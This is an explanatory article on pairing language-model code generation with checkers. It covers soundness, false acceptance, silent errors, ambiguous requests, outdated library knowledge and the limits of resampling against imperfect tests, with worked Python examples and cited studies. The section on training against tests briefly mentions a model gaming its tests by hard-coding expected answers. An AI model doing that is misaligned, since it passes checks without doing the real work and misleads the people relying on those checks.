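# Checking programs written by language models: fast approximate generation and exact verification

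## The basic idea: guess a program, then check it

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its training text includes a lot of source code, so it can write a program from a description in ordinary English. The code is often correct, but a wrong program can look just like a right one. Program verification is a much older field, whose methods for establishing that a program does what it should range from running it on a few inputs to proving a theorem about it. The two can be combined by having the model quickly guess a program. A separate procedure, often slower and more exact, is then used to decide whether to accept it.

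### From tokens to candidate programs

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. The network computes a probability for every token that could follow the text so far. The software that runs the model picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. A short function takes perhaps a hundred of these steps, and none of them executes the code. The model therefore produces code that is likely given the request and the code in its training data.

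Since the draw is random, the same request can yield a different program each time. A *candidate program* is a program that a model has produced and that nobody has accepted yet. Sampling several candidates means repeating the request and keeping every result. A model that gets a task right one time in five will probably produce at least one correct program in twenty attempts, but someone or something still has to find it. A *checker* is any procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate program. A single test is a checker, and so is a proof checker, a small program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of a logic.

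### A function that is nearly right

Suppose the request is for a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list, and the model produces this Python:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

On the list [5, 3, 7], the variable `best` starts at 0, rises to 5, stays there when the loop reaches 3, and rises to 7, so the function correctly returns 7. On [-4, -2], neither number is larger than 0, so `best` never changes and the function returns 0 instead of -2. The function fails on every list of only negative numbers and on no others, so someone who tests it on prices, ages or populations may never see it fail. Starting with `best = numbers[0]` fixes the error.

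Checking a program exactly requires a *specification*, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. Here, the specification is that for every non-empty list of numbers, the result must occur in the list and no number in the list may exceed it. Returning 0 for [-4, -2] violates the first condition because 0 is not in the list.

A test needs only one input and the right output for that input. The *oracle* is whatever determines the right output. It can be a person who reads the list, Python's built-in `max` function, or the specification itself, since anyone can evaluate its two conditions on a given output. If the only test is [5, 3, 7], the checker accepts the faulty function. Accepting a wrong program is called a *false acceptance*. Rejecting a correct program is a *false rejection*, which happens if the test's author types 5 instead of 7 as the expected answer, or if a proof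 tool runs out of time.

A *sound checker* never accepts a program that violates the specification it checks. No finite set of tests is sound for `largest`, because some program will pass them all and still fail on an untested list. A checker that rejects every program is sound but useless. Even a sound checker can accept a wrong program if the specification doesn't capture what the person wanted.

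### When recognising an answer is easier than producing one

The economist Gary Smith has argued that none of this helps a person who could not have written the program. Anyone who knows the answer has no need to ask a language model, Smith (2025) wrote, and "if you don't know the answer, you can't trust one." The evidence was a question about tic-tac-toe on a board rotated by 90 degrees, reproduced in *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. Rotating the board does not change the game, but the answers from four chatbots discussed which direction of rotation would trouble expert players more. One answer included the claim that turning the board left would break the players' muscle memory.

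Bob Carpenter, who works on statistical software, replied in a comment on *chatbot still cant handle tic tac toe* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2025) that Smith had overlooked the difference between producing a correct answer and verifying one. Carpenter uses chatbots to write plotting code because he can't remember the exact commands for putting one axis on a logarithmic scale and removing the tick marks from another. He used to search through documentation at length to find them, but he can see at a glance whether the finished plot has a logarithmic axis.

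Carpenter connected this with the complexity classes P and NP. Roughly, P contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve, and NP contains those for which a fast algorithm can confirm a "yes" when given the right evidence. One problem in NP is whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Finding a colouring may take a vast search, but checking a proposed one only requires looking at each border once. A good guesser followed by a fast verifier can therefore save most of the work, regardless of how the guesser arrived at its guess.

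The analogy holds well for a single answer and less well for a program. You can check a map colouring by looking at it, but reading a program does not, in the same way, settle whether it is correct for every input it might receive. No algorithm can decide, for every program and every specification, whether the program satisfies the specification; this follows from results on computability that go back to Alan Turing. Checkers therefore attempt something more limited. Some try a sample of inputs, some handle only restricted kinds of program or property, and some require a proof along with the program. Requiring a proof restores Carpenter's asymmetry, because proofs can be very hard to find but can be checked mechanically, step by step. Even for single answers, checking is not always less work than computing. To confirm that 7 is the largest number in a list, you have to go through the whole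 list, just as you would to find the largest number in the first place.

Gelman had already partly answered Smith in the earlier post by noting that expert users are between knowing the answer and not knowing it, because they can test a possible answer when they see one. *Generate but verify*, a later post on Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, combined the two positions, arguing that chatbots were good at generating and bad at verifying, and that problems arose when people skipped the verifying. Readers' experiences differed. One said a subtle bug was harder to find than the code was to write. Another asked Claude for complicated database queries, which came back quickly and clearly laid out but were usually wrong. This reader still preferred this to writing them, because the errors were quick to spot.

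So Carpenter is right when the user has a check that takes less work than producing the answer and would expose the errors that matter. For example, a user can easily see that a plot lacks a logarithmic axis. Smith is right when the user has no such check, or has one that misses the error. Someone who runs `largest` on [5, 3, 7] and sees a 7 has checked the program on one input, but is still trusting it to handle negative numbers. Even with Carpenter's plots, a glance at the axis would not reveal that the code had dropped a tenth of the data before drawing them.

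### Earlier ways of separating the two jobs

The idea of checking a producer's output without proving the producer correct is decades older than language models. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) proposed program checkers, each designed for one computational problem. A checker judges the answer a program gives on a particular input, without trying to prove the program correct in general. A checker for `largest` would accept the 7 and reject the 0 on [-4, -2] before anyone relied on it. Later work made checking easier by having the program output an easily confirmed witness with each answer. For example, a program that decides whether two colours are enough for a network of points and lines can output the colouring if they are, or a loop with an odd number of points if they are not.

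In 1998 Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, in *Translation Validation*, applied the idea to compilers, which translate source code into another, usually lower-level, language. Proving a whole compiler correct is extremely laborious, and every revision means redoing the proof, which discourages improvements. They proposed checking each translation instead. An analyser compares the source program with the compiler's output and produces either a proof that the output implements the source or a counterexample in which the two behave differently. A separate proof checker, simple enough to verify almost by inspection, then checks the proof.

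Their example was a small program in SIGNAL, a language for control systems, that reads a number, counts down from it to 1 and reads the next. The compiler had turned it into a loop in C with many intermediate steps. The translation is correct if the variables' values at one fixed point in the loop always form a sequence that the source program could have produced. Checking this doesn't require knowing how the compiler produced the loop, so in principle a language model could have written it instead. One large difference is that a compiler starts from a source program with an exact meaning, which serves as the specification, while a request in English has no such exact meaning.

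In proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program does the hard work of proving it safe, and the receiver only checks the proof. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, considered an operating system kernel, the central part of the system, that has to run code from an untrusted source. The kernel's owner publishes a safety policy, and the supplier must attach a formal proof that the code obeys it. Necula described the mechanism in more detail a year later in *Proof-Carrying Code*. The receiver computes a logical formula from the code itself, chosen so that the code is safe if the formula is true, and then checks that the attached proof proves that exact formula. If someone tampers with both the code and the proof and the check still succeeds, the altered code is also safe. The receiver has to trust only the simple checking procedure and the policy.

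One of Necula's examples was a hand-optimised function that adds up the integers in a list. The proof established that the function reads only permitted memory and that, if it finishes, it returns an integer. It did not establish that this integer is the sum, so a function that always returned 0 could have had an equally valid proof.

### Language models as the fast half

*Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Nye, Tessler and colleagues, 2021) uses a language model as the producer. It borrows two terms from psychology, "System 1" for quick, intuitive thought and "System 2" for slow, deliberate thought, which Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made famous. In a well-known puzzle that shows the difference, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents,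 but many people immediately say 10 cents, as did GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A single addition exposes the mistake, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

Their system wrote short stories rather than programs. GPT-3 proposed each sentence and, in a second step, translated it into a formal fact. A checker then accepted or rejected that fact using a small hand-written model of the story's world. For example, if Daniel had picked up the apple, the checker rejected a sentence in which Mary dropped it, and GPT-3 had to propose another. Over 50 stories, the checker rejected 53.1% of the proposed sentences, and every story needed at least one replacement. A harder test used stories about family relationships and a different language model to propose sentences. Allowing up to ten attempts per sentence raised the share of stories with no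 detected contradictions from 36.4% to 93.5%.

That last figure slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the same checker did both the filtering and the counting. Better evidence comes from human readers, who preferred the checked continuation about 80% of the time when shown pairs on which the two versions disagreed. When Nye and colleagues replaced the rules with another neural network trained to detect contradictions, the preference almost disappeared. The gain here depended on rules that tracked who was holding what and who was related to whom. But those rules covered only a few facts, and someone had to write them by hand. Jigsaw, a Microsoft system from about the same time, applied checks and automatic repairs to code that a language model had written.

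Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed a general form of this arrangement in *LLMs Can’t Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. The language model suggests a plan, and a bank of external critics examines it. Some critics judge style, and these may be language models themselves. Others check correctness, and these can be simulators, formal plan verifiers or unit tests (small tests of one part of a program). A critic's reply, which can be just "try again" or a full list of errors, goes back to the model for the next attempt. The loop ends when every correctness critic accepts the plan. If those critics are sound, so is the whole system, however poor the model, but the system can find a correct plan only if the model suggests one.

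In their experiments with puzzles about stacking blocks, GPT-4 alone solved about a third of the problems. When a verifier reported its errors back to it, the success rate rose to 82% within 15 rounds. When they disguised the names of the actions and objects, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program, the success rate with the verifier was only about 10%. In a separate test on colouring networks, GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them, and letting it criticise its own work made the results worse because it rejected correct colourings it had already produced. A language model may therefore be bad at checking solutions even when they are easy to check. These scores come from models of 2023 and 2024 and don't show what current models can do, but the point about soundness does not depend on them.

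Such designs are attractive mainly because fluent guesses and careful checks have different strengths, as the comparison with human thought suggests. The comparison is limited, because slow thought in people makes mistakes and can solve problems as well as judge solutions, while a test suite or proof checker only checks solutions. The design in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* is closer to Kahneman's picture. Its controller tries out a plan from a fast language model and, if the plan falls short and time allows, calls a slower conventional planner to solve the problem from scratch.

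The comparison is also out of date in treating the model as the fast half. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that a system which spends the same time on every token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. But current models write long stretches of intermediate reasoning before they answer, so they can spend far more time on a hard question than on an easy one. Carpenter described these "thinking" modes as guessing and verifying in their own right. Coding agents, which are models set up to use tools, also run their programs and read the error messages. Another reader of Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science reported in August 2025 that an agent built on GPT-5 had done most of the debugging on about 1,400 lines of Python.

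Coding agents now do much of the checking while they write the code, and the kind of check matters. A model that rereads `largest` may accept `best = 0` for the same reasons that made the line likely. If the agent runs the function on [-4, -2], it gets 0, but the correct answer is -2.

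## Why generated code can look right and be wrong

An error in a program is *loud* if the computer reports it. If a model writes `return maximum(numbers)` and no function called `maximum` exists, Python stops and prints the unknown name and the line number. Other crashes are also loud, as are compile errors, where the compiler finds something it cannot translate. An error is *silent* if the program runs to the end and returns a wrong answer, as `largest` does when it returns 0 for [-4, -2].

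A compiler can find an undeclared variable without any information about the program's purpose. To find a wrong total, a checker needs an oracle, or at least some property that the right total must have. Loud errors that occur on every run are easy to deal with, because one run exposes them and a coding agent can use the message in its next attempt. The remaining errors are mostly silent, along with crashes on inputs that nobody has tried. People find these harder too. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire in which 34 software practitioners and researchers rated syntax errors among the easiest to fix. The errors they found hard to diagnose were misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases, meaning unusual inputs that a program must still handle.

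### How often each kind occurs

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, gave six models 1,651 programming-contest problems in five languages. They sampled five programs per problem and ran each on three to ten tests. The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest of the six, and Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model. The last column gives wrong outputs as a share of all failures.

| Model and language | Passed | Wrong output | Too slow | Crashed | Did not compile | Wrong output, share of failures |
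|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, Python | 70% | 23% | 5% | 2% | 0% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, C++ | 68% | 25% | 3% | 1% | 3% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Rust | 67% | 21% | 3% | 3% | 6% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Python | 38% | 34% | 10% | 17% | 1% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, C++ | 35% | 32% | 5% | 3% | 26% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Rust | 24% | 17% | 4% | 13% | 42% | 22% |

The stronger model makes fewer errors, but more of them are silent. In Rust, a language with strict rules and fewer published examples, the share of programs that don't compile drops from 42% to 6%, while the share with wrong output rises slightly because more programs run far enough to produce output. Some of the wrong outputs may only be formatting errors, such as an extra printed line. All six models are well behind current ones, so the pass rates are out of date, but the shift towards silent errors probably still holds because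 agents that compile and run their own code remove compile errors and crashes first.

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, August 2026), the largest error study so far, doesn't help with silent errors. It leaves out wrong outputs and timeouts, because sorting those would mean judging what each program was supposed to do. The study covers 86,726 faulty C++, Java, C and Rust programs from seven models, sorted by type of error. Of these, 52,669 did not compile and 34,057 crashed in at least one test. In C++, 56.6% of the compile errors were missing imports, where a program uses a library without the line that loads it. In Rust, 43.4% were mismatched types, the most common kind. GPT-oss 120B, the newest and largest model, made only 102 compile errors in C++, while Qwen2.5 14B made 2,486. GPT-4.1-mini did the sorting, and agreed with human labels on 81% to 91% of a sample, depending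 on the language and kind of error.

The survey by Gao and colleagues covers silent errors but can't show how often they occur. Of the 126 studies they reviewed, which run to June 2026, 83% reported functional bugs, where a program does the wrong thing. In that figure, a study that found one wrong answer counts as much as one that found thousands. They also note that the studies rarely report causes specific to AI. There are good reasons to think that each of the causes below produces silent errors, but there are no reliable figures for how many.

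### Likely code can omit a rare case

A model learns to produce code that resembles its training data, and much published code handles the ordinary case and stops there. Here is a function that merges overlapping bookings for a meeting room, each given as a start and an end hour:

```python
def merge_bookings(bookings):
    bookings.sort()
    merged = [bookings[0]]
    for start, end in bookings[1:]:
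        if start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = end
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The function correctly merges bookings from 9 to 12 and from 11 to 14 into one from 9 to 14. But it merges bookings from 9 to 17 and from 10 to 11 into one from 9 to 11, so the room appears free from 11 to 17. It should keep the later of the two end times, with `max(merged[-1][1], end)`. The two versions differ only when one booking lies inside another, so the faulty one will pass most casual tests.

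Gao and colleagues show a GPT-3.5 function that checks whether the keys in a dictionary are all lower case or all upper case. It tests the case of the first key without checking that the key is text, so it crashes if that key is a number. In the August study, Nogueira and colleagues saw that generated programs often lacked basic checks on their input.

Repeated sampling provides some further evidence. In the PROBE study, Nogueira and colleagues found that allowing five attempts typically raised the share of tasks solved by no more than 10 to 12 percentage points. If attempts were independent with the same odds, a model in the study that solved 36% of Python tasks per attempt would solve about 89% within five. The gain is smaller because failures cluster on the same problems. This is partly because some problems are too hard for the model, but we would also expect clustering if the most likely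 version of a program contains the mistake and the model keeps producing it.

Longer reasoning lets a model list unusual inputs before it writes any code, and an agent can then run the code on them. The measured benefit is sometimes small. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 48.8% of contest problems without thinking and 50.0% with it. But the thinking runs had an output cap of 8,192 tokens, which leaves little room to reason about a hard problem.

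### One request, several readings

The main subject of that experiment was requests with something missing. English requests often allow more than one program, even when they seem clear. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, give the example of removing duplicates from a list while keeping the order of what remains. Here are two ways to do it:

```python
def drop_repeated(numbers):
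    return [n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1]

def keep_first(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

On [1, 2, 2, 3], `drop_repeated` returns [1, 3] and `keep_first` returns [1, 2, 3]. Neither function has a bug, but a program that uses one when the user wanted the other is wrong, and no compiler error or crash will reveal the mistake.

Yang and colleagues took 1,304 Python tasks and used a model to write four ambiguous versions of each. The ambiguous versions lowered the share of programs that passed on the first attempt by an average of 7.22 percentage points across six models. GPT-4's programs for the same request also disagreed more often. On one set of tasks, the share of pairs that gave different test results rose from 14.1% with clear requests to 28.3% with ambiguous ones. The tests accept only the original meaning, so a program that follows another sensible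 reading counts as a failure. This is a harsh standard for the models, but a user who meant something else would also get a program that does the wrong thing. The newest of the six models dates from January 2025.

Fang and colleagues tested somewhat newer models and let them ask questions. They deleted one to three necessary facts from each of 419 contest problems and supplied a missing fact whenever a model asked for it. GPT-5 solved 52.5% of the complete problems but 41.1% of the incomplete ones. It asked an average of 0.70 questions per problem, although about 1.65 facts were missing. Thinking did not make Claude Sonnet 4.5 ask more questions. It solved 38.2% of the incomplete problems without thinking and 34.3% with it.

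Ambiguity explains only part of that drop. In one example, the deleted sentence guaranteed that a stack of cards would never be empty, and the generated program began with an empty stack and crashed. But the remaining text stated that the stack started with 100 cards, so the model seems to have misread the problem.

Telling models to look for ambiguity doesn't clearly solve the problem either. When Yang and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 whether requests were ambiguous, it flagged nearly all the ambiguous ones, but about half of its warnings were about clear requests. A user who gets that many needless warnings will soon stop reading them. Agents can also look at the surrounding code to see which reading fits. Running the program isn't enough to show which reading is right, because `drop_repeated` and `keep_first` both run without errors.

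A request can be ambiguous even when it includes source code. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an article from the software security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a C function that adds 1 to an integer. Asked to translate it into Python, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 all returned `n + 1`. In C, adding 1 to the largest value the type can hold has no defined result, while Python returns a larger number. The Python version agrees with the C version wherever C defines a result, so the article's claim that the models missed a change of meaning seems too strong. The translation is wrong only if the C programmer was relying on what a particular compiler did with the overflow, which can't be determined from the request.

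### Predicting what code does without running it

When a model writes a loop, it has to get right what the loop will do to data that changes as it runs. This function should remove the negative numbers from a list:

```python
def drop_negatives(numbers):
    for x in numbers:
        if x < 0:
            numbers.remove(x)
    return numbers
```

A Python function that loops over a list and removes each negative number from it looks right when read as English. Given [3, -1, -2, 5], however, it returns [3, -2, 5]. Python keeps track of the loop's position in the list. When the loop removes -1 from the second position, -2 moves into that position, and the loop goes on to the third, so it skips -2. The function works if no two negative numbers are next to each other. To find the mistake, a reader has to follow both the list and the position at each step.

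Current models are much better than earlier ones at predicting what a program will do without running it, but only if they reason at length. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) tested this on 400 cases drawn from 371 Python and C++ programs, giving models the code and the input but no way to run anything. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning predicted the final output correctly in 93.0% of cases with a short run and in 77.0% when the same program got an input that made it run longer. It gave the correct values of variables partway through a loop 65.5% of the time. With minimum reasoning, the three figures were 46.2%, 32.9% and 7.8%. The longer inputs also changed which branches the programs took and how large the numbers became, so length alone may not explain the drop. On a complicated routine from a graph library, the best setting answered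 6 of 120 questions correctly.

Models can make very simple mistakes in written-out reasoning. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) describes a model that counted a list of 50 a's and 50 b's as 48 plus 48. In other cases, the model followed every step correctly and then reported a final answer different from the one it had reached.

A simpler task is to predict whether a program will run at all. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (September 2026), Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues took 491 valid programs in a small C-like language and made five invalid versions of each, for instance by inserting a division by zero. They gave the models the formal rules of the language and asked them to name the rule that an invalid program broke. On short programs adapted from human-written ones, the three best models scored 97% to 99%. When the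 researchers swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that a plus sign meant subtraction and an asterisk meant division, the same models scored between 71% and 81%. In the altered language, `3045 * 0` is a division by zero, but it looks like a harmless multiplication.

The most common mistake was to predict that an invalid program would run. Counting normal and altered rules together, the three best models each made this mistake on 509 to 779 of the 4,860 invalid short programs, or 10% to 16%. On longer programs that a model had translated from C++, it accounted for 695 of DeepSeek-Qwen 32B's 822 mistakes. Five in six of the programs were invalid, so there were many more chances to make this mistake than the opposite one. The study tested only small open models, and its results can't be assumed to hold for the strongest current ones. Still, it is direct evidence that habits from training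 can override rules stated in the prompt.

It is less certain how much weak prediction contributes to wrong programs, because a model may get better at tracing code without writing better code. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* describes an experiment in which Meta trained a model on step-by-step records of Python programs running. The model's accuracy at predicting the output of short functions rose from 44.6% to 73.9%. After further training, its success rate at fixing problems in real software barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%.

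Tools have changed this cause more than any other. *Codoku* (2026) reports that an agent using GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 tasks in CRUXEval, a well-known set of prediction problems about short Python functions, each within five minutes. An agent can run the function and read off the answer. But this only shows what the code does on the inputs the agent tries. Running `drop_negatives` on [3, -1, 5], for example, gives the right answer and doesn't reveal the bug.

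### Missing and outdated facts

A model's training data ends on a certain date, and it usually doesn't include the private code that a new function has to fit into. Suppose that a shop's software already has a function called `order_total`, and the model adds this:

```python
def total_with_shipping(order):
    # Add the flat $5 shipping fee
    return order_total(order) + 5
```

If `order_total` returns an amount in cents, the customer pays five cents for shipping. Nothing in these three lines is wrong by itself, because the error depends on the unit `order_total` returns, which is set in another file.

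Outdated knowledge of a library or language can make generated code crash or silently give a wrong result. Version 2.0 of the data library pandas removed the `append` method for tables, so code that calls it now stops with an error message. The call `round(2.5)` gave 3.0 in Python 2 but gives 2 in Python 3, without any warning.

Most of the measurements concern old calls rather than wrong answers. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues of *deprecated* calls, which still exist but which a library's maintainers advise against and may later remove. The models used deprecated calls at rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. These are not error rates, because a deprecated call often still works. According to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), the same study named the age of the training data as the main reason models use deprecated calls. Another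 study cited in *When LLMs Lag Behind* found that even the best models succeeded only 48% to 51% of the time when asked for code that fits a particular library version.

Newer models have more recent training data, but it still ends before the model is used. According to *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026), GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, eleven months before the paper appeared. Tools are a better remedy because an agent can open the installed version of a library or read the definition of `order_total`, though it still has to look in the right place.

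Trail of Bits describes a plausible but wrong fix by Claude. Vendetect, the company's tool for detecting copied code, had crashed on a user's files, and the user asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a recursive function, one that calls itself, and rewrote it as a loop. Deep recursion can crash a Python program, but this function's inputs never led to more than a few levels. The actual cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which the user's Mac could not distinguish. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool then produced empty output without reporting an error. The project's unit tests did catch the problem. This is only one anecdote, but the fix looked reasonable to anyone who, like Claude, didn't know these facts.

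### Training against tests

After learning from existing text, recent models go through further training in which they attempt programming tasks and receive a reward based on the result. For code, the reward often comes from running tests. Suppose that one task is to count the words in a text, and the tests expect 3 for "the cat sat" and 1 for "hello":

```python
def count_words(text):
    return text.count(" ") + 1
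```

`count_words` passes both tests, but it returns 3 instead of 2 for "the cat" with two spaces between the words. `len(text.split())` also passes both tests, and it handles double spaces and empty text correctly. The two programs earn the same reward, so nothing in this task makes the model more likely to write the better one.

The reward is the same for programs that differ only on untested inputs, so training can leave silent errors even when the model doesn't deliberately game its tests by, say, writing the expected answers into the program. The number of these errors depends on the quality of the tests, and developers publish little about the tests they train on. Public test sets give some reason for concern. Gao and colleagues cite an analysis by Koohestani and colleagues that found incorrect tests and insufficient coverage in HumanEval, one of the most widely used sets of Python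 tasks.

The same training can also reduce silent errors. `count_words` would fail a test with a double space and earn a lower reward, and a model trained on many such tests can learn to handle unusual inputs in general. Longer reasoning and tool use make programs more likely to pass the available tests, but if those tests are weak, more wrong patches will pass too.

### Why tidy code proves so little

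When a person writes code, good names and clear comments are some evidence that they were careful and may well have considered cases such as an empty list. A language model produces good names because they are common in its training data, whether or not the logic is right. The names and layout of `merge_bookings` would be the same if its error were fixed.

A sign of quality is evidence that a program is correct only if it is more common in correct programs than in wrong ones. As an invented example, suppose that 70% of a model's programs are correct, and that 99% of the correct ones and 98% of the wrong ones have sensible names. Sensible names then raise the probability that a program is correct from 70% to 70.2%. If they appeared in 90% of correct programs and only 45% of wrong ones, as they might among programs written by students, the probability would rise to 82%.

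In the PROBE study, Nogueira and colleagues found that harder problems sharply reduced the share of correct programs but did not widen the gap in code quality between generated and human-written programs. They measured quality by things like length and the number of branches, so this is evidence about structure more than about names or comments.

Confident explanations have the same weakness. Claude's proposed fix for Vendetect came with a detailed report and no expression of doubt, and the engineer who reviewed it at Trail of Bits had written the original function and still found the diagnosis plausible at first. The explanation came from the same mistaken assumption as the code, so it could not serve as a second opinion. (The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens are a separate signal from its wording.)

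Comments are still useful as claims to check. In `total_with_shipping`, the comment mentions a $5 fee and the code adds 5, so a reviewer has reason to check whether `order_total` returns dollars or cents.

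## The accuracy and cost of a guesser and a checker together

A checker's verdict can greatly change the probability that a program is correct, while sensible names barely change it. The probability after the verdict depends on three numbers: the share *p* of a model's candidates that are correct, the chance *t* that the checker accepts a correct candidate, and the chance *f* that it accepts a wrong one. The checker rejects a correct candidate with probability 1 − *t*, and a sound checker with the right specification has *f* = 0.

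### How often an accepted program is correct

If a model with *p* = 0.6 generates 1,000 candidates, a checker with *t* = 1 and *f* = 0.1 accepts all 600 correct ones and 40 of the 400 wrong ones, so about 94% of the 640 accepted programs are correct. If *p* is only 0.1, the same checker accepts all 100 correct candidates and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so only about 53% of the accepted programs are correct. The checker's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second it receives more wrong programs and fewer correct ones.

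In general, a candidate is correct and gets accepted with probability *pt*, and is wrong and gets accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The share of accepted programs that are correct is therefore

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The denominator is the chance that the checker accepts any one candidate. Someone who keeps drawing candidates until the checker accepts one will need, on average, one divided by that chance:

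1 / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table shows both quantities for a checker that accepts every correct program (*t* = 1).

| Share of candidates correct (*p*) | Accepted programs correct, *f* = 0.1 | Average draws, *f* = 0.1 | Accepted programs correct, *f* = 0.01 | Average draws, *f* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 94% | 1.6 | 99% | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 81% | 2.7 | 98% | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 5.3 | 92% | 9.2 |
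| 0.01 | 9% | 9.2 | 50% | 50 |

Drawing candidates until one passes does not improve these percentages. More draws raise the chance that some candidate passes, but the accepted program is still a random one from those that pass, and the share of correct programs among those is fixed. With *p* = 0.1, *f* = 0.1 and a limit of ten draws, the user gets a correct program 46% of the time, a wrong one 42% of the time and nothing 12% of the time. Without the limit, the user always gets a program eventually, and it is correct 53% of the time and wrong 47% of the time.

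Acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is correct by *t*/*f*. If *p* = 0.1, the odds are 1 to 9, and a checker with *t*/*f* = 10 raises them to 10 to 9. For 99% of accepted programs to be correct, *t*/*f* would have to be 891, so the checker could accept at most about one in 900 wrong programs. At *p* = 0.6, a ratio of 66 is enough. A very lenient checker barely changes the odds. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that when language models review code, the lenient ones accept most wrong programs, which puts *t*/*f* below 2. The strict ones reject about half of the correct programs.

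False rejections do less harm, as long as more draws are available. A sound checker with *t* = 0.5 still delivers only correct programs, but at *p* = 0.1 it needs 20 draws on average instead of 10. With a single draw, a false rejection loses a correct program. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported in open-source software. A coding agent solved 32.5% of them in one attempt. When a language model scored the patches and the system discarded the low-scoring ones, the share solved fell to 25.1%.

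### What repeated sampling can gain

If the checker is good, many attempts by a weak model can solve more problems than one attempt by a strong model. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how often at least one of many attempts was correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of the same kind of problem, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also cost less than one with GPT-4o ($10.80 against $39 for the whole set) and solved more problems (29.6% against 24.0%).

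These experiments used the same tests to pick out successful attempts and to define success, which makes *f* zero by definition. A developer who wants a bug fixed usually has no finished set of tests for the fix, so the 56% measures what the model can produce given a perfect way of choosing among its attempts.

Brown and colleagues found that even these tests were flaky for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, meaning they could accept a program on one run and reject the same program on the next. Two of the problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference solutions sorted the elements, but some generated programs did not, and passed only when the elements happened to come out in the right order. With 250 attempts at a problem, there are many chances for such a program to pass by luck.

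They found the opposite error in CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest problems. For 35 of 122 problems, at least one solution that the collection lists as correct failed the tests. Some tests required one particular output where the problem allowed several. Others used inputs that broke the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specified a positive number. On such a problem, a model has to guess which output the tests accept as well as solve the task.

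Faulty tests may reject correct work more often than they accept incorrect work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit of the tests for a benchmark in which coding agents revive old software. The audit found 28 defects, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. The two defects that accepted incorrect work may still matter more, because generating more programs can't make up for them.

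### The limit on resampling with fallible tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used this point to argue against the hope that cheap models could replace expensive ones by making many attempts. Resampling can't lower the share of accepted programs that are wrong, so that share limits accuracy whatever the computing budget. If a strong model is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, and only 85% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, the weak model can't catch up even with unlimited free attempts.

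To test whether this ceiling applies to real models, they used HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short Python tasks. Each has an extended version, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests. The original tests served as the checker, and the extended tests determined whether an accepted program was correct. For each model, they collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. They excluded tasks with apparently broken tests, leaving 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks.

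One task asks for only the positive numbers in a list. A model called CodeGen-6B produced this:

```python
def get_positive(l: list):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

One program turns 2.7 into 2 but still passes, because the original tests for its task contain only whole numbers. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct. Programs that passed only the original tests also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than correct ones did.

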